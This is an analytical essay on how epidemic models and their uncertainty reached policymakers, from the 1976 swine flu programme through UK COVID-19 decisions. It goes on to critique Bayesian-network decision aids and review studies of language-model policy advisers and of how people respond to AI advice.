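In early 1976, investigators confirmed 13 cases of swine influenza, one of them fatal, among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. Nobody found it spreading between people anywhere else. Within weeks, President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate the entire American population. The next government's health secretary, Joseph Califano, commissioned a review of the episode from a political scientist and a physician, published as *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978).

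The advisers had no epidemic model in the modern sense. They relied on a theory that influenza pandemics arrive about once a decade, and they knew that a related virus had caused the pandemic of 1918. Their estimate of the danger changed as it passed up through the government:

| Date in March 1976 | Who | How likely a pandemic was |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | Most members of the vaccine advisory committee, privately | Between 2% and 20% |
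| 13th | David Sencer, head of the federal disease control agency, in a memo | "a strong possibility" |
| 15th | A health official, when health secretary David Mathews asked for the probability | "Unknown" |
| 15th | Mathews, in a note to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans" |

Two years after the meeting, the committee members told Neustadt and Fineberg what they had thought the odds of a pandemic were. They had not argued over these odds at the meeting because they regarded them as personal judgement, not scientific fact. They may have remembered lower odds than they had believed at the time, since they had since learned that the pandemic had not come.

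Mathews also merged two questions in his note, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be exceptionally deadly. A repeat of 1918 required both. If the two were independent and each had a 20% chance, the chance of both was 4%. If each had a 2% chance, it was 0.04%. On Mathews's figure of a million deaths, the expected toll was 40,000 in the first case and 400 in the second. Within the range of the experts' private odds, the expected benefit of the programme, which Sencer estimated would cost $134 million, could therefore vary a hundredfold.

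Stating the odds of a pandemic might not have changed the decision to make the vaccine. Mathews told the reviewers that any probability above zero was enough if there was time to act, because "you can't face the electorate later" and explain that two or five per cent had seemed too low. He seems to have understood that a pandemic might be unlikely, but he had political reasons for acting anyway, and he also favoured vaccination for its own sake.

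The odds mattered more for the next decision, which was whether to inject the vaccine or store it. Russell Alexander, a committee member, asked at what point the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile instead. According to a reporter who was present, nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already dismissed stockpiling, because immunity takes two weeks to develop and air travel could spread the virus across the country faster than that. Sencer's memo combined manufacture and vaccination in a single "go or no go" decision, rather than presenting this serious objection as one side of an open question. The manufacturers' need to order eggs set the deadline. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, saw no reason to decide on manufacture and vaccination separately.

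Vaccinations began on 1 October, when the virus still showed no sign of spreading. More than 40 million people had been vaccinated by 16 December, when the government suspended the programme to investigate a link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and occasionally death. Neustadt and Fineberg blamed, among other things, specialists' overconfidence in theories based on little evidence and a failure to address uncertainty in a way that prepared officials to reconsider. The advisers should have stated their odds, and the plan should have included a second decision.

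Califano's own experience better supports the Calgary engineers. Soon after taking office in 1977, he had to decide whether to release a vaccine against another influenza strain. The vaccine was available only in combination with the swine flu vaccine. A lawyer by training, he recalled that he knew "so little that it was difficult even to determine the questions to ask". But he was describing ignorance of the subject rather than trouble with probabilities.

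### The foot-and-mouth cull of 2001

Officials acted quickly on models during the British foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001. By late March, vets were confirming dozens of infected farms a day. Modellers advised the government that the epidemic would continue to grow unless it slaughtered livestock on infected farms within 24 hours and on neighbouring farms within 48. The government adopted both targets. One of the modellers, Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London, said in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that his advisory work began with this epidemic.

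The last of 2,026 infected farms was confirmed in September. By then, more than six million animals had been slaughtered, some for welfare reasons because farmers could not move or feed them. Veterinary critics, including Paul Kitching, Michael Thrusfield and Nick Taylor, argued that new cases had peaked at about the time the neighbour cull began. Because animals take several days to show signs of the disease, infections must have peaked earlier, and something else must have caused the decline. The critics credited the ban on moving livestock and the faster slaughter on infected farms. They also objected that a rule based on farm boundaries overrode the judgement of vets who could see that a particular neighbouring farm was at little risk.

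The modellers replied that an epidemic can still do great damage after its peak, and that in their simulations a weaker cull led to more infected farms. The critics' point about timing is strong evidence that the neighbour cull did not cause the peak, but it doesn't show that the cull was useless afterwards. The modellers' reply depends on the kind of model that the critics distrusted. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the cull, so any estimate of its benefit has to come from a model.

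The dispute also does not show that officials misunderstood the advice. The interviews with users of these models suggested that many relied on the modellers to judge a model's quality. If the cull was a mistake, someone with the standing to question the models before the government acted would have helped more than clearer charts.

### Report 9 and the first lockdown

Accounts of Britain's decisions in March 2020 often focus on one model. On 16 March, the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team estimated in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Report 9) that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain if nobody took any precautions. The government asked people that day to avoid unnecessary contact, and ordered them to stay at home a week later. In *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling*, Horner and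 Symons (2020) call Imperial's simulator arguably the most influential scientific software in the history of public health policy.

The estimated number of deaths was not new, though. The government's own modelling group had warned of more than 500,000 deaths in a report of 2 March, according to Grey and MacAskill of Reuters. Simple multiplication gives a similar figure without a simulator. If 80% of 67 million people catch a virus that kills 1% of those infected, about 536,000 die.

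Report 9 mattered more for its assessment of the government's existing plan, which was to slow the epidemic without stopping it, an approach called mitigation. Report 9 estimated that even the best version of this plan would leave about 250,000 people dead and require roughly eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide. It recommended suppression, which meant reducing contacts until infections fell.

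The team gave results for reproduction numbers from 2.0 to 2.6 and said it was unlikely that people would take no precautions at all. Thorén and Gerlee's *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* nevertheless lists the Imperial model among those that "wildly exaggerated" deaths and hospital admissions. That criticism is unfair when applied to the figure of 510,000 deaths, which assumed a country that did nothing. For scenarios closer to what Britain did, the later sensitivity study of CovidSim suggested that Imperial's published figures were too low.

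The advice had more serious problems before Report 9:

- **Growth.** In mid-March, SAGE thought that cases were doubling every five to six days. Ferguson's later estimate, in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), was 3.7 to 4.2 days, which he says was within the range that Report 9 explored. Over a week, infections multiply by 2.2 to 2.6 at the slower rate and by 3.2 to 3.7 at the faster one, so a week's delay cost much more than officials had reason to think.
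- **Caution.** Ferguson's team published an estimate of the virus's fatality rate on 11 February. The government's modelling group did not report one in its consensus statement until after 1 March, because, he says, it wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups.
- **Options.** John Edmunds, another leading modeller, told the Inquiry that the group had been slow to study lockdowns closely, because he was unsure whether "such radical measures were politically acceptable".

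Edmunds's admission shows that the modellers, contrary to the usual complaint, did consider politics. They guessed what ministers would accept and left out the option that ministers soon needed. The Inquiry's report on government decisions, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), attributes such caution to the government's failure to state its objectives and limits.

The advisers also disagreed with one another. Channel 4 News' *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020) describes a paper of 9 March, apparently written for the modelling group, in which Steven Riley of Imperial urged the government to abandon mitigation. Other advisers feared that people would tire of restrictions imposed too early. Heneghan and Jefferson, long-standing critics of lockdowns, complain in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025) that the Inquiry did not explore why advisers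 had left such assumptions unchallenged.

Ministers still bear some of the blame. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) reports the Inquiry's finding that all four UK governments failed to appreciate the scale and urgency of the threat early in 2020. They had known for weeks that the worst case was catastrophic, but they apparently treated it as a figure for planners to note and did not ask how soon they would know whether it was coming true.

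### How much ministers understood

The diary of Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, is the strongest evidence that a decision maker struggled with the numbers. Vallance wrote that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, was "bamboozled", and that watching him "get his head round stats" was "awful", according to Today in the Markets' *Boris Johnson was 'bamboozled' by scientific data, UK Covid inquiry told*. He also wrote that Johnson had great difficulty with the difference between relative and absolute risk. The difference matters for policy because a measure that halves each person's risk of death may prevent one death per ten people or one per million, depending on how high the risk was to begin with.

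Johnson was not the only one. Barker's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* relays the finding that many ministers lacked confidence in their ability to understand technical material. The Independent reported that Vallance also complained that nobody in the prime minister's office or the Cabinet Office had really "taken time to understand the science advice on two metres", the distance people were to keep from one another. Not taking the time is a different fault from being unable to understand the advice, and no way of presenting probabilities helps someone who has not read it.

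Vallance told the Inquiry that he wrote the diary to unwind at the end of the day and never meant anyone to read it. Exasperation may have led him to exaggerate, but he may also have been franker in the diary than in official statements. He partly defended Johnson, explaining that the prime minister had studied no science since his teens and usually understood after repeated explanations. He also recalled an international call on which scientific advisers laughed in recognition when one of them said their country's leader had enormous trouble with exponential curves.

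Johnson said that Vallance and the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, "did an excellent job of presenting the science". People can misunderstand a presentation and still think it excellent, so his praise is weak evidence that he followed it. The diary supports the Calgary engineers more directly than anything in the surveys, but it contains no decision that Johnson would clearly have made differently if he had understood the statistics. His hesitation over lockdowns could equally have come from a dislike of restricting people's freedom or fear of economic damage.

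The advice system also made some explanations harder to obtain. SAGE's official output was a set of consensus minutes. This format dates from a review of the 2009 influenza pandemic, which recommended giving ministers a single rounded statement. Whitty explained that such a statement gives a central view and, where necessary, "the spread of opinion or uncertainty around that central view". But a minister who received the minutes could not question the people who disagreed. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, set up a separate advisory group partly because Scottish ministers could not question SAGE directly. In Northern Ireland, ministers received no summary of SAGE's papers until late April 2020.

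Officials also often asked poor questions. Vallance said that the questions were "too granular for the evidence that was available", and that requests to test very specific policies overwhelmed the modellers. An official who asks for the effect of opening one kind of shop a week earlier may get a number, but a model that cannot predict total infections within a factor of two is unlikely to get such a small difference right.

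Ministers added to the confusion by telling the public that they were "following the science". According to the summary in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the Inquiry concluded that this gave the misleading impression that they were acting on SAGE's advice alone, while the economic advice they received remained much more opaque. Vallance felt that ministers were using the scientists as "human shields". A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) in defence of SAGE argues that SAGE's role was to advise and that elected politicians had to balance the competing considerations. This is right in principle, although advisers who recommend suppression, as the Imperial team did in Report 9, have already done some of the balancing.

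### The chart of 31 October 2020

On 31 October 2020, Johnson announced a second lockdown for England. At the press conference, Vallance showed curves from several modelling teams for the coming winter if the government took no further measures. The highest, from Public Health England and Cambridge University, peaked at more than 4,000 deaths a day, about four times the peak of the first wave. The slide labelled the curves as scenarios, not predictions, but news reports focused on the 4,000 figure.

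Modellers had produced the scenarios about three weeks earlier, in early October, to help revise the government's worst-case plan. The Cambridge group had since published lower estimates. The highest curve implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the start of November, when the actual average was below 300.

Actual deaths can be used to test the scenario's figure for early November, but not its December peak of 4,000, because the lockdown intervened. People who die of COVID-19 have usually been infected for about three weeks, so almost everyone who died by 1 November had caught the virus before government policy could depart from the scenario's assumptions. Deaths had therefore already shown the curve to be wrong before Vallance presented it.

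If deaths double every two weeks, a curve that is three and a half times too high is about 25 days ahead of the epidemic. Starting the same scenario from the correct number would mainly have postponed the peak. The critics' evidence showed that officials had somewhat more time than the chart implied. Hospitals were still filling up, though, and the evidence did not show that a winter without restrictions would have been safe.

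Officials later corrected a mistake on a second slide, which showed projections for the next six weeks, lowering the top of its range from 1,500 deaths a day to 1,000. A few days after the press conference, Vallance told a parliamentary committee that he had presented the 4,000 figure as an older scenario, and that he regretted it if this had not been clear.

The Office for Statistics Regulation responded on 5 November by criticising the government for quoting figures without promptly publishing the data and assumptions behind them, which could confuse the public and undermine confidence. Its head, Humpherson (2023), describes the office as the independent regulator of all official statistics in the UK. It did not rule on whether the models were right. Publishing the data and assumptions would have let outsiders discover how old the chart was before the press conference rather than after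 it.

The Spectator Australia's *Why was an erroneous graph used to justify the second lockdown?* (2023) asks whether "poorly drafted models" had led the government into lockdown on a false premise. The government used the chart to justify the decision in public, but that does not mean the chart caused the decision. SAGE had put a short lockdown at the top of its list of options on 21 September, well before anyone drew the chart, and Johnson had rejected one. The Inquiry criticised him for acting too late. It found that weak restrictions and his "oscillation" had allowed the virus to keep spreading, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 Report finds "inexcusable" mistakes*, published by lawyers who represented bereaved families.

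The press conference was thus mainly a failure of communication, based on a model that had already gone wrong. It also gave evidence to cite to people who suspected the government of frightening the public into compliance. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), a critique by statisticians, quotes advice from the first wave that "the perceived level of personal threat needs to be increased" among people who felt too safe. Officials who want to persuade people have a reason to prefer the highest curve, but people who later learn that it was out of date can reasonably discount the next one.

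### Reopening England in 2021

The British government used uncertain models better in early 2021, when it planned the end of England's third lockdown, after changing how modellers and officials worked together. The head of the Cabinet Office's Covid-19 Taskforce began attending SAGE and modelling meetings in December 2020, which gave the modellers a better idea of what policies were conceivable. Angela McLean, a senior scientific adviser, joined the taskforce analysts' meeting every morning and described their work to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) as "a really fantastic sort of network for collaborators".

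The modellers compared faster and slower timetables for lifting restrictions. All led to another wave of infections, and faster ones generally led to a larger wave. How much larger depended on how well the vaccines prevented transmission and how many people would accept them, neither of which anyone knew well in February. The government responded with a four-step plan. The steps were at least five weeks apart, to allow four weeks for data on the previous step to arrive and one week's notice for businesses. Before each step, ministers would check the vaccination programme, the vaccines' effectiveness, the pressure on hospitals and any new variants.

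The check on variants failed in June because the delta variant was spreading fast, so the government postponed the last step by four weeks, until 19 July, to give more people time to get their second dose. This time the forecasts were too high. The day before reopening, Ferguson said that 100,000 cases a day were almost inevitable, but reported cases peaked below 55,000 a day that month and then fell for a while.

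The plan identified the unknowns that mattered and left time to measure them, which is roughly what Alexander had asked for in 1976. This meant that in February, officials did not need an accurate forecast for July. However, businesses stayed closed for longer than they might have, and many people still died that year. Officials could include waiting periods only because vaccination was reducing the danger every week, whereas in March 2020 every week of waiting had increased it.

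### Judging decisions by their outcomes

A decision's outcome does not prove whether the decision was sensible. Suppose vaccinating against a new virus is worthwhile whenever the chance of a deadly pandemic is above 5%, and a government vaccinates against ten viruses that each have a 10% chance of causing one. Every decision is right, yet on average nine of the ten programmes will, like the one in 1976, guard against a pandemic that never comes. *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* (Lipsitch, 2009) describes how officials must act while the threat is still modest, and must weigh the small but nearly certain harm of a measure against a much larger harm that may never arrive.

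Americans remember the 1976 response as a fiasco because officials acted against a pandemic that never came. Many Britons see March 2020 the same way, though there officials waited while a pandemic spread. It is fairer to judge officials by what they could have known and whether they took obvious precautions against being wrong. By this standard, Sencer was wrong to refuse to discuss stockpiling, and would have been even if the virus had spread, because he could have planned for both possibilities. Britain was wrong to use a three-week-old scenario, however many people later died. It is much harder to say whether a minister with the evidence of 16 March should have ordered a lockdown that day. The modelling group's warning two weeks earlier was a reason to order one, but SAGE had estimated slower growth in the epidemic.

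The Inquiry accepted the view of most witnesses that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. Its executive summary also stated that modelling "has established" that this would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that this wording overstated the certainty of the result. The research paper behind it, by Edward Knock and colleagues, had estimated 25,600 deaths (95% range 15,900 to 38,400) with an earlier lockdown, instead of 48,600. Even if the model was right, an earlier lockdown could therefore have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives.

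The regulator found a second problem when it consulted Ferguson, who had given the figure in evidence. In the model, both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March came a week earlier. The summary described a lockdown on 16 March but did not mention voluntary measures on 9 March. Without those earlier measures, people would have gone on mixing normally for another week, so the lockdown would presumably have saved fewer lives than stated in the summary.

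In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary replied that "established" had been too definitive and that the main report had used more cautious language. He maintained that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model, and that the research paper had not made clear that the voluntary measures moved too. The Inquiry's staff had years to work on the report and no epidemic to manage, but they still left out the range and the conditions when they shortened 800 pages to a summary. They have since introduced stricter checks on the statistics in their summaries.

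## Bayesian networks and AI systems as aids between model and expert

The Inquiry's staff lost a range and a condition while shortening a report, and the same can happen whenever people pass a model's results on to a minister. The Calgary engineers Yanushkevich and Shmerko saw a technology gap at this point and wanted a program to do part of the work of passing results on. They proposed a separate decision aid for each expert, tailored to a field such as hospitals, schools, transport or policing. Each aid would use the epidemic model's output to calculate the risks in its field, and the experts would then agree on a joint decision.

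Each aid is built around a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. The aid reports risk, which both Calgary papers define as a function of an event's cost and its probability. The simplest version multiplies the two, so a 10% chance of losing 50 hospital beds counts the same as a 5% chance of losing 100.

To allow for poor data, Yanushkevich and Shmerko borrow the Admiralty Code, which NATO uses to grade intelligence. A letter grades the reliability of the source and a number grades the credibility of the information, so C4 means doubtful information from a fairly reliable source. In an epidemic, the letter could grade a survey and the number the test it relied on. This would be useful because an epidemic curve rarely shows how good the tests behind it were. But the proposal has no rule for turning grades into probabilities, and the Calgary group's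 one worked example does not use them.

### How a Bayesian network works

Each node in a Bayesian network represents an uncertain quantity, such as whether a person is infected. Each arrow runs from a cause (the "parent") to something it directly influences, and the arrows may never form a loop. Every node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete set of values:

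P(X₁, …, Xₘ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₘ | parents of Xₘ)

A Bayesian network can greatly reduce the number of probabilities a modeller has to specify. For ten yes-or-no quantities, a modeller who knew nothing about causes would need 1,023 probabilities. If each quantity depends directly on at most two others, 40 are enough.

When somebody enters a fact, the program updates the other probabilities with Bayes' rule:

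P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

P(hypothesis) is the prior, the probability before seeing the data, and P(hypothesis | data) is the posterior, the probability afterwards.

One example is the COVID-19 outbreak aboard the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt in early 2020, which Lai and Yanushkevich used for their demonstration. Payne, Smith-Jeffcoat and colleagues (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2 Infections and Serologic Responses*, tested and questioned 382 volunteers from the crew, of whom 238 (62%) had caught the virus. Of those infected, 18.5% reported no symptoms, compared with 37.5% of the others. The probability that a volunteer without symptoms had caught the virus is therefore 0.62 × 0.185 / (0.62 × 0.185 + 0.38 × 0.375), or about 45%. This matches the raw counts, in which 44 of the 98 volunteers without symptoms had caught it.

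### The network for the aircraft carrier

Lai and Yanushkevich's network has arrows from seven preventive measures to a "prevention index", and from age and sex to a "vulnerable" node. These two nodes and the infection rate determine whether a crew member has COVID-19, which influences symptoms and test results.

The index for a single measure is 1 + (β − α)/β, where α is the share infected among volunteers who took the measure and β is the share infected among those who did not. Of the 283 volunteers who wore face coverings, 158 (55.83%) had caught the virus, compared with 80 of the 99 (80.81%) who did not wear them. The index for face coverings is therefore 1 + (80.81 − 55.83)/80.81, or 1.3091. For someone who takes several measures, the network multiplies the indices.

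The last column of the table comes from Payne and colleagues. It divides the odds of infection among people who took a measure by the odds among those who did not, so 1 means no difference.

| Measure | Infected, with measure | Infected, without | Index | Odds ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face covering | 55.8% | 80.8% | 1.31 | 0.30 (0.17–0.52) |
| Keeping distance | 54.7% | 70.0% | 1.22 | 0.52 (0.34–0.79) |
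| Avoiding common areas | 53.8% | 67.5% | 1.20 | 0.56 (0.37–0.86) |
| Hand sanitiser | 61.5% | 73.1% | 1.16 | 0.59 (0.24–1.44) |
| Hand washing | 62.1% | 64.5% | 1.04 | 0.90 (0.42–1.94) |
| Cleaning berths | 61.9% | 63.1% | 1.02 | 0.95 (0.61–1.47) |
| Cleaning workspaces | 63.5% | 57.3% | 0.89 | 1.30 (0.78–2.16) |

With the infection rate set to 70%, the network calculates that 71.71% of the crew would catch the virus if nobody took any measures. If everybody took all the beneficial ones, which gives an index of about 2.3, the figure would fall to 48.92%. A captain could use these numbers to decide which measures to order.

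### Associations read as effects

The index attributes every difference between the two groups to the measure. The network therefore lowers the index of anyone who cleans their workspace, as if cleaning made people ill, though chance is a more likely explanation for the difference. The odds ratio for cleaning workspaces could plausibly be anywhere from 0.78 to 2.16, so the data are compatible with a benefit as well as with considerable harm. The ranges for hand sanitiser, hand washing and cleaning berths also include 1. The network is meant to help experts with uncertainty, but it discards the uncertainty in all seven indices by using them as exact numbers.

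Differences too large to be due to chance may still have another cause. Payne and colleagues did not adjust the odds ratios for other differences between the volunteers, and crew members who kept their distance may have worked in less crowded parts of the ship. The volunteers also described their own behaviour, and 235 of them said they had already tested positive, which may have affected what they remembered.

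Multiplying the indices adds the assumption that the measures are independent of one another. Lai and Yanushkevich admit that this is doubtful, because cautious people tend to take several measures at once. The results depend heavily on it. Suppose a crew member who takes no measures has a 70% chance of infection, and take the differences in infection rates at face value:

| Assumption | Chance of infection with all beneficial measures |
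|---|---|
| All six beneficial differences are separate effects | 24% |
| Only the three statistically clear differences are separate effects | 30% |
| Only face coverings work, and the other differences arise because the same people wore them | 48% |

A captain who sees 48.92% on a screen has no way of knowing that other reasonable assumptions would halve it.

A more basic problem is that the network leaves out transmission between people. Lai and Yanushkevich were surprised that the prevention index hardly changed the estimated infection rate, and attributed this partly to their assumption that the two were independent. In a real outbreak, one person's face covering also protects others. If everyone's precautions cut transmission by 30%, a reproduction number of 1.4 falls to 0.98 and the outbreak shrinks, a much larger benefit than a 30% lower risk for one sailor. The example also contains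 no epidemic model and analyses a survey taken after most of the infections had happened, so it does not show that the aid can turn a model's output into something an expert can use.

### Errors in the formulas

Both Calgary papers swap the names in Bayes' rule, calling P(hypothesis | data) the prior and P(hypothesis) the posterior, and leave out the division by P(data). These errors probably didn't affect the results, because the software applies the rule itself. In the text, Lai and Yanushkevich also misstate the percentages of infected and uninfected people who had no symptoms as 11.52% and 14.14%, which are shares of all 382 volunteers (44/382 and 54/382). The correct figures, 18.49% and 37.50%, appear in their table, and the network's results match the table.

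The formula for infection is a more serious matter:

P(has COVID-19) = infection rate / prevention index × (V + 1)

V is 1 for a vulnerable person and 0 for anyone else. With an infection rate of 70% and an index of 1, the formula gives a vulnerable person a 140% probability of infection (0.7 × 2), but the published results show 79%. For a person who is not vulnerable, the formula gives 70% and the published results show 47%. The program must have done something that the paper does not describe, so readers cannot reproduce the fall from 71.71% to 48.92%.

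The formula also handles the index oddly. Volunteers with face coverings had a 31% lower infection rate, but the formula divides the probability by 1.31, which lowers it by only 24%.

The 70% infection rate is doubtful too. Lai and Yanushkevich obtained it by dividing about 1,000 infections by 1,417 service members. But Payne and colleagues give 1,417 as the number staying on the ship or at the base in Guam when they recruited volunteers, and about 1,000 as the number of infections found during the outbreak. According to *Genomic and virologic characterization of samples from a shipboard outbreak of COVID-19*, the crew numbered 4,779, of whom 1,331 (28%) had suspected or confirmed infections.

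In some other calculations, Lai and Yanushkevich treated every infection rate as equally likely. This lowered the prior probability of infection to 46%, and the network then estimated a 30% chance that a crew member without symptoms had the virus. Among the volunteers whose data they used, 45% of those without symptoms had it. The difference could matter to a captain deciding whether to quarantine people who feel well.

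Another flaw is that the network's risk score leaves out how likely infection is, so it would be the same for a ship with one infected sailor as for a ship with a thousand. The score assigns a penalty of 4 to each missed infection and 3 to each detected one, then weights these penalties by how often the test misses or detects an infection. With a miss rate of 9.79%, the score is 4 × 0.0979 + 3 × 0.9021, or about 3.10. A second score, for false alarms, counts 16 people as healthy because they had antibodies but had not reported an earlier positive test, although the network counts the same people as infected elsewhere.

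The engineers could correct all these errors without abandoning the idea, but neither paper tested the aid on users. The proposed criterion for success is acceptance by experts in the field, which is a weak standard because people in the chart experiments often trusted displays that misled them.

### Better-built networks

A Bayesian network can combine measurements with expert judgement when data are scarce, as they are at the start of an epidemic. It can also do calculations that people find hard. Many of the policymakers tested in Paris, for example, seemed to have trouble combining probabilities across two stages of chance.

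A network also requires its builders to state each assumption separately. For swine flu in 1976, it would have needed one probability that the virus would spread and another that it would be exceptionally deadly. The health secretary's note merged the two. With a network, an official who disagreed could have said which probability they disputed.

The technique can also handle some of the problems aboard the carrier. If crowded jobs led people both to clean more and to catch the virus, the builder could add a node for job type, with arrows to cleaning and infection. The network would then compare people with similar jobs. This requires data on jobs, and Lai and Yanushkevich note that they lacked data on where crew members were and how crowded those places were.

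*Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks* (Mascaro, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the careful construction of two networks of what the virus does inside the body, one for the initial infection of the airways and lungs and one for complications in other organs. A modeller led online workshops in which groups of medical specialists discussed the literature. The team then checked the results in individual meetings with experts, some of whom had not taken part before. Altogether, 35 experts contributed 126 hours. The team also published a dictionary that defines each quantity, explains its causes and cites supporting research. They left out one proposed explanation for patients who had dangerously low oxygen but did not feel breathless, because the evidence was too speculative.

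This work established only which arrows to draw. The probabilities in the published networks are rough indications, and Mascaro and colleagues planned to estimate proper ones from patient databases. They warn that modellers may have to abandon even an expert-approved network if it does not fit the data. They could consult so many specialists partly because Australia had very few COVID-19 cases at the time, whereas experts in a badly hit country would have been treating patients.

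Their networks mostly leave out feedback, such as lung damage that makes the blood more acidic, which damages the lungs further. A dynamic Bayesian network can include feedback by repeating each node at successive points in time. An aid for epidemics would need something similar, because today's infections cause next week's.

Bayesian networks may be best suited to narrower choices. *Being Bayesian in the 2020s* describes CoRiCal, an Australian calculator that used a Bayesian network to help people weigh the benefits of COVID-19 vaccines against rare side effects. *A Bayesian network analysis quantifying risks versus benefits* addresses the same choice for the Pfizer vaccine, which in rare cases causes inflammation of the heart muscle. In both examples, the options are clear and the probabilities come from large numbers of people. An official deciding whether to close schools because of a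 new virus has neither clear options nor probabilities based on that much data.

### Language models as policy advisers

Researchers have recently built aids around large language models, which can read guidelines as well as data and explain a recommendation in plain language. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, assigned a language model to each of several American states and replayed April to December 2020 in a simulation. Every few weeks, the models exchanged information and decided how to spread incoming travellers over the following weeks, without changing the total. In the simulation with five states, this led to 26% fewer infections and 34% fewer deaths than the real policies.

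The same advice might not have saved a third of the lives lost in practice, because the simulation assumed that states could ration arrivals week by week and that travellers would comply. The "expert-guided" alternative, which the language models also beat, was a fixed rule written by the researchers and involved no experts during the simulated epidemic. The training data of a language model trained after 2020 may also have included accounts of how the epidemic went.

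*EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system. A language model proposes measures, a separate model trained on past epidemics predicts their consequences, and the system stores lessons from these trial runs for later decisions. For the omicron wave in the United States, the recommended measures would have led to an estimated 59% fewer hospital admissions over eight weeks than the measures actually taken, compared with 38% for the best rival method.

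The comparison depends on the predictive model's estimates of what different measures would have done. According to that model, the country would have had almost four times as many admissions with no measures, and nobody can check this against the record. Memon and colleagues did check a similar result on artificial data by running the recommendations through the independent simulator that had generated the data. The reduction was 26% in that simulator and 22% in the system's own model. The system was therefore not merely exploiting faults in its own model, but it was still tested only in simulation.

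Fixed public-health rules defined which measures were appropriate in each situation, and 41% of the system's proposals fell outside them, nearly always because it kept masks and testing in place while a wave was declining. Memon and colleagues classed only 2% as unsafe, and the system would refer those to a human for approval.

The predictive model's 95% intervals contained only about 68% of outcomes, so they were too narrow, and Memon and colleagues warn against treating them as calibrated. They ran five versions of the model and found that their forecasts differed most when the errors were largest, so officials could use large differences as a sign that a forecast was unreliable. When the system applied lessons from omicron to a first wave in a population without immunity, it responded too weakly, and outcomes were 12% worse. Lessons from past outbreaks may therefore mislead officials when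 they face an unfamiliar virus, which is when they most need help.

A language model can also explain the projections to decision makers, as civil servants did in Britain. In *EpiNarrate*, Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues (2026) had language models summarize three rounds of projections from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub. They measured what share of the numbers in each summary was correct and how many of the main findings in the experts' own summaries it covered.

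| System | Numbers verified as correct | Coverage of experts' main findings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, asked directly | 88–100% | 28–40% |
| EpiNarrate | 89–100% | 44–78% |

GPT-5.5 rarely got a number wrong, but it missed important findings, including that the epidemic would have two peaks. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse, and in one round it described the COVID-19 projections as influenza projections. EpiNarrate first calculates valid comparisons between scenarios, such as two that differ only in who gets a booster vaccine, and then a language model writes them up. The evaluation somewhat favours EpiNarrate because the other models received only a sample of the data. A language model also checked the summaries, and Datta and colleagues acknowledge that it made mistakes. None of the scores specifically measured whether a summary stated the ranges or made clear that the figures were conditional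 on a scenario, details that people tend to omit.

None of these studies tested an AI adviser with officials during an outbreak. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026) describes real-world tests of AI policymakers as "not yet feasible". But researchers could already have officials manage a simulated epidemic, give only some of them AI advice, and compare their decisions.

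### How people respond to AI advice

Experiments on other subjects give some idea of what might happen. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong, so following its advice did not help.

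In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask the AI system. In a later experiment that also measured confidence, access to AI advice raised confidence from 30 to 76 but lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. When people gained ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they asked for advice less often and answered somewhat more accurately, but in that experiment they still declined only 2% of the time. Showing the advice automatically had much the same effect as letting people request it.

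Participants could not have known that the researchers had picked questions the AI system would answer wrongly, and trusting a usually reliable source is reasonable. Officials also have more at stake than the participants' ten cents. Still, the result is worrying for epidemics, in which "we don't know yet" is often the right answer. An expert given a fluent recommendation might not stop to notice that the data cannot support any recommendation.

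Stating the AI system's uncertainty may help only a little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants rated on a seven-point scale how confident they were in decisions made with AI advice. Their ratings averaged 5.78 both when the system explained its uncertainty and when it explained nothing. They were more confident when the system was more certain, but only by about a quarter of a point. Longer explanations can do harm. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reviews an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper also cites evidence that explanations can improve judgement when they show how the model's reasoning differs from the user's. A Bayesian network could do this by showing experts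 which arrow or probability differs from their own view.

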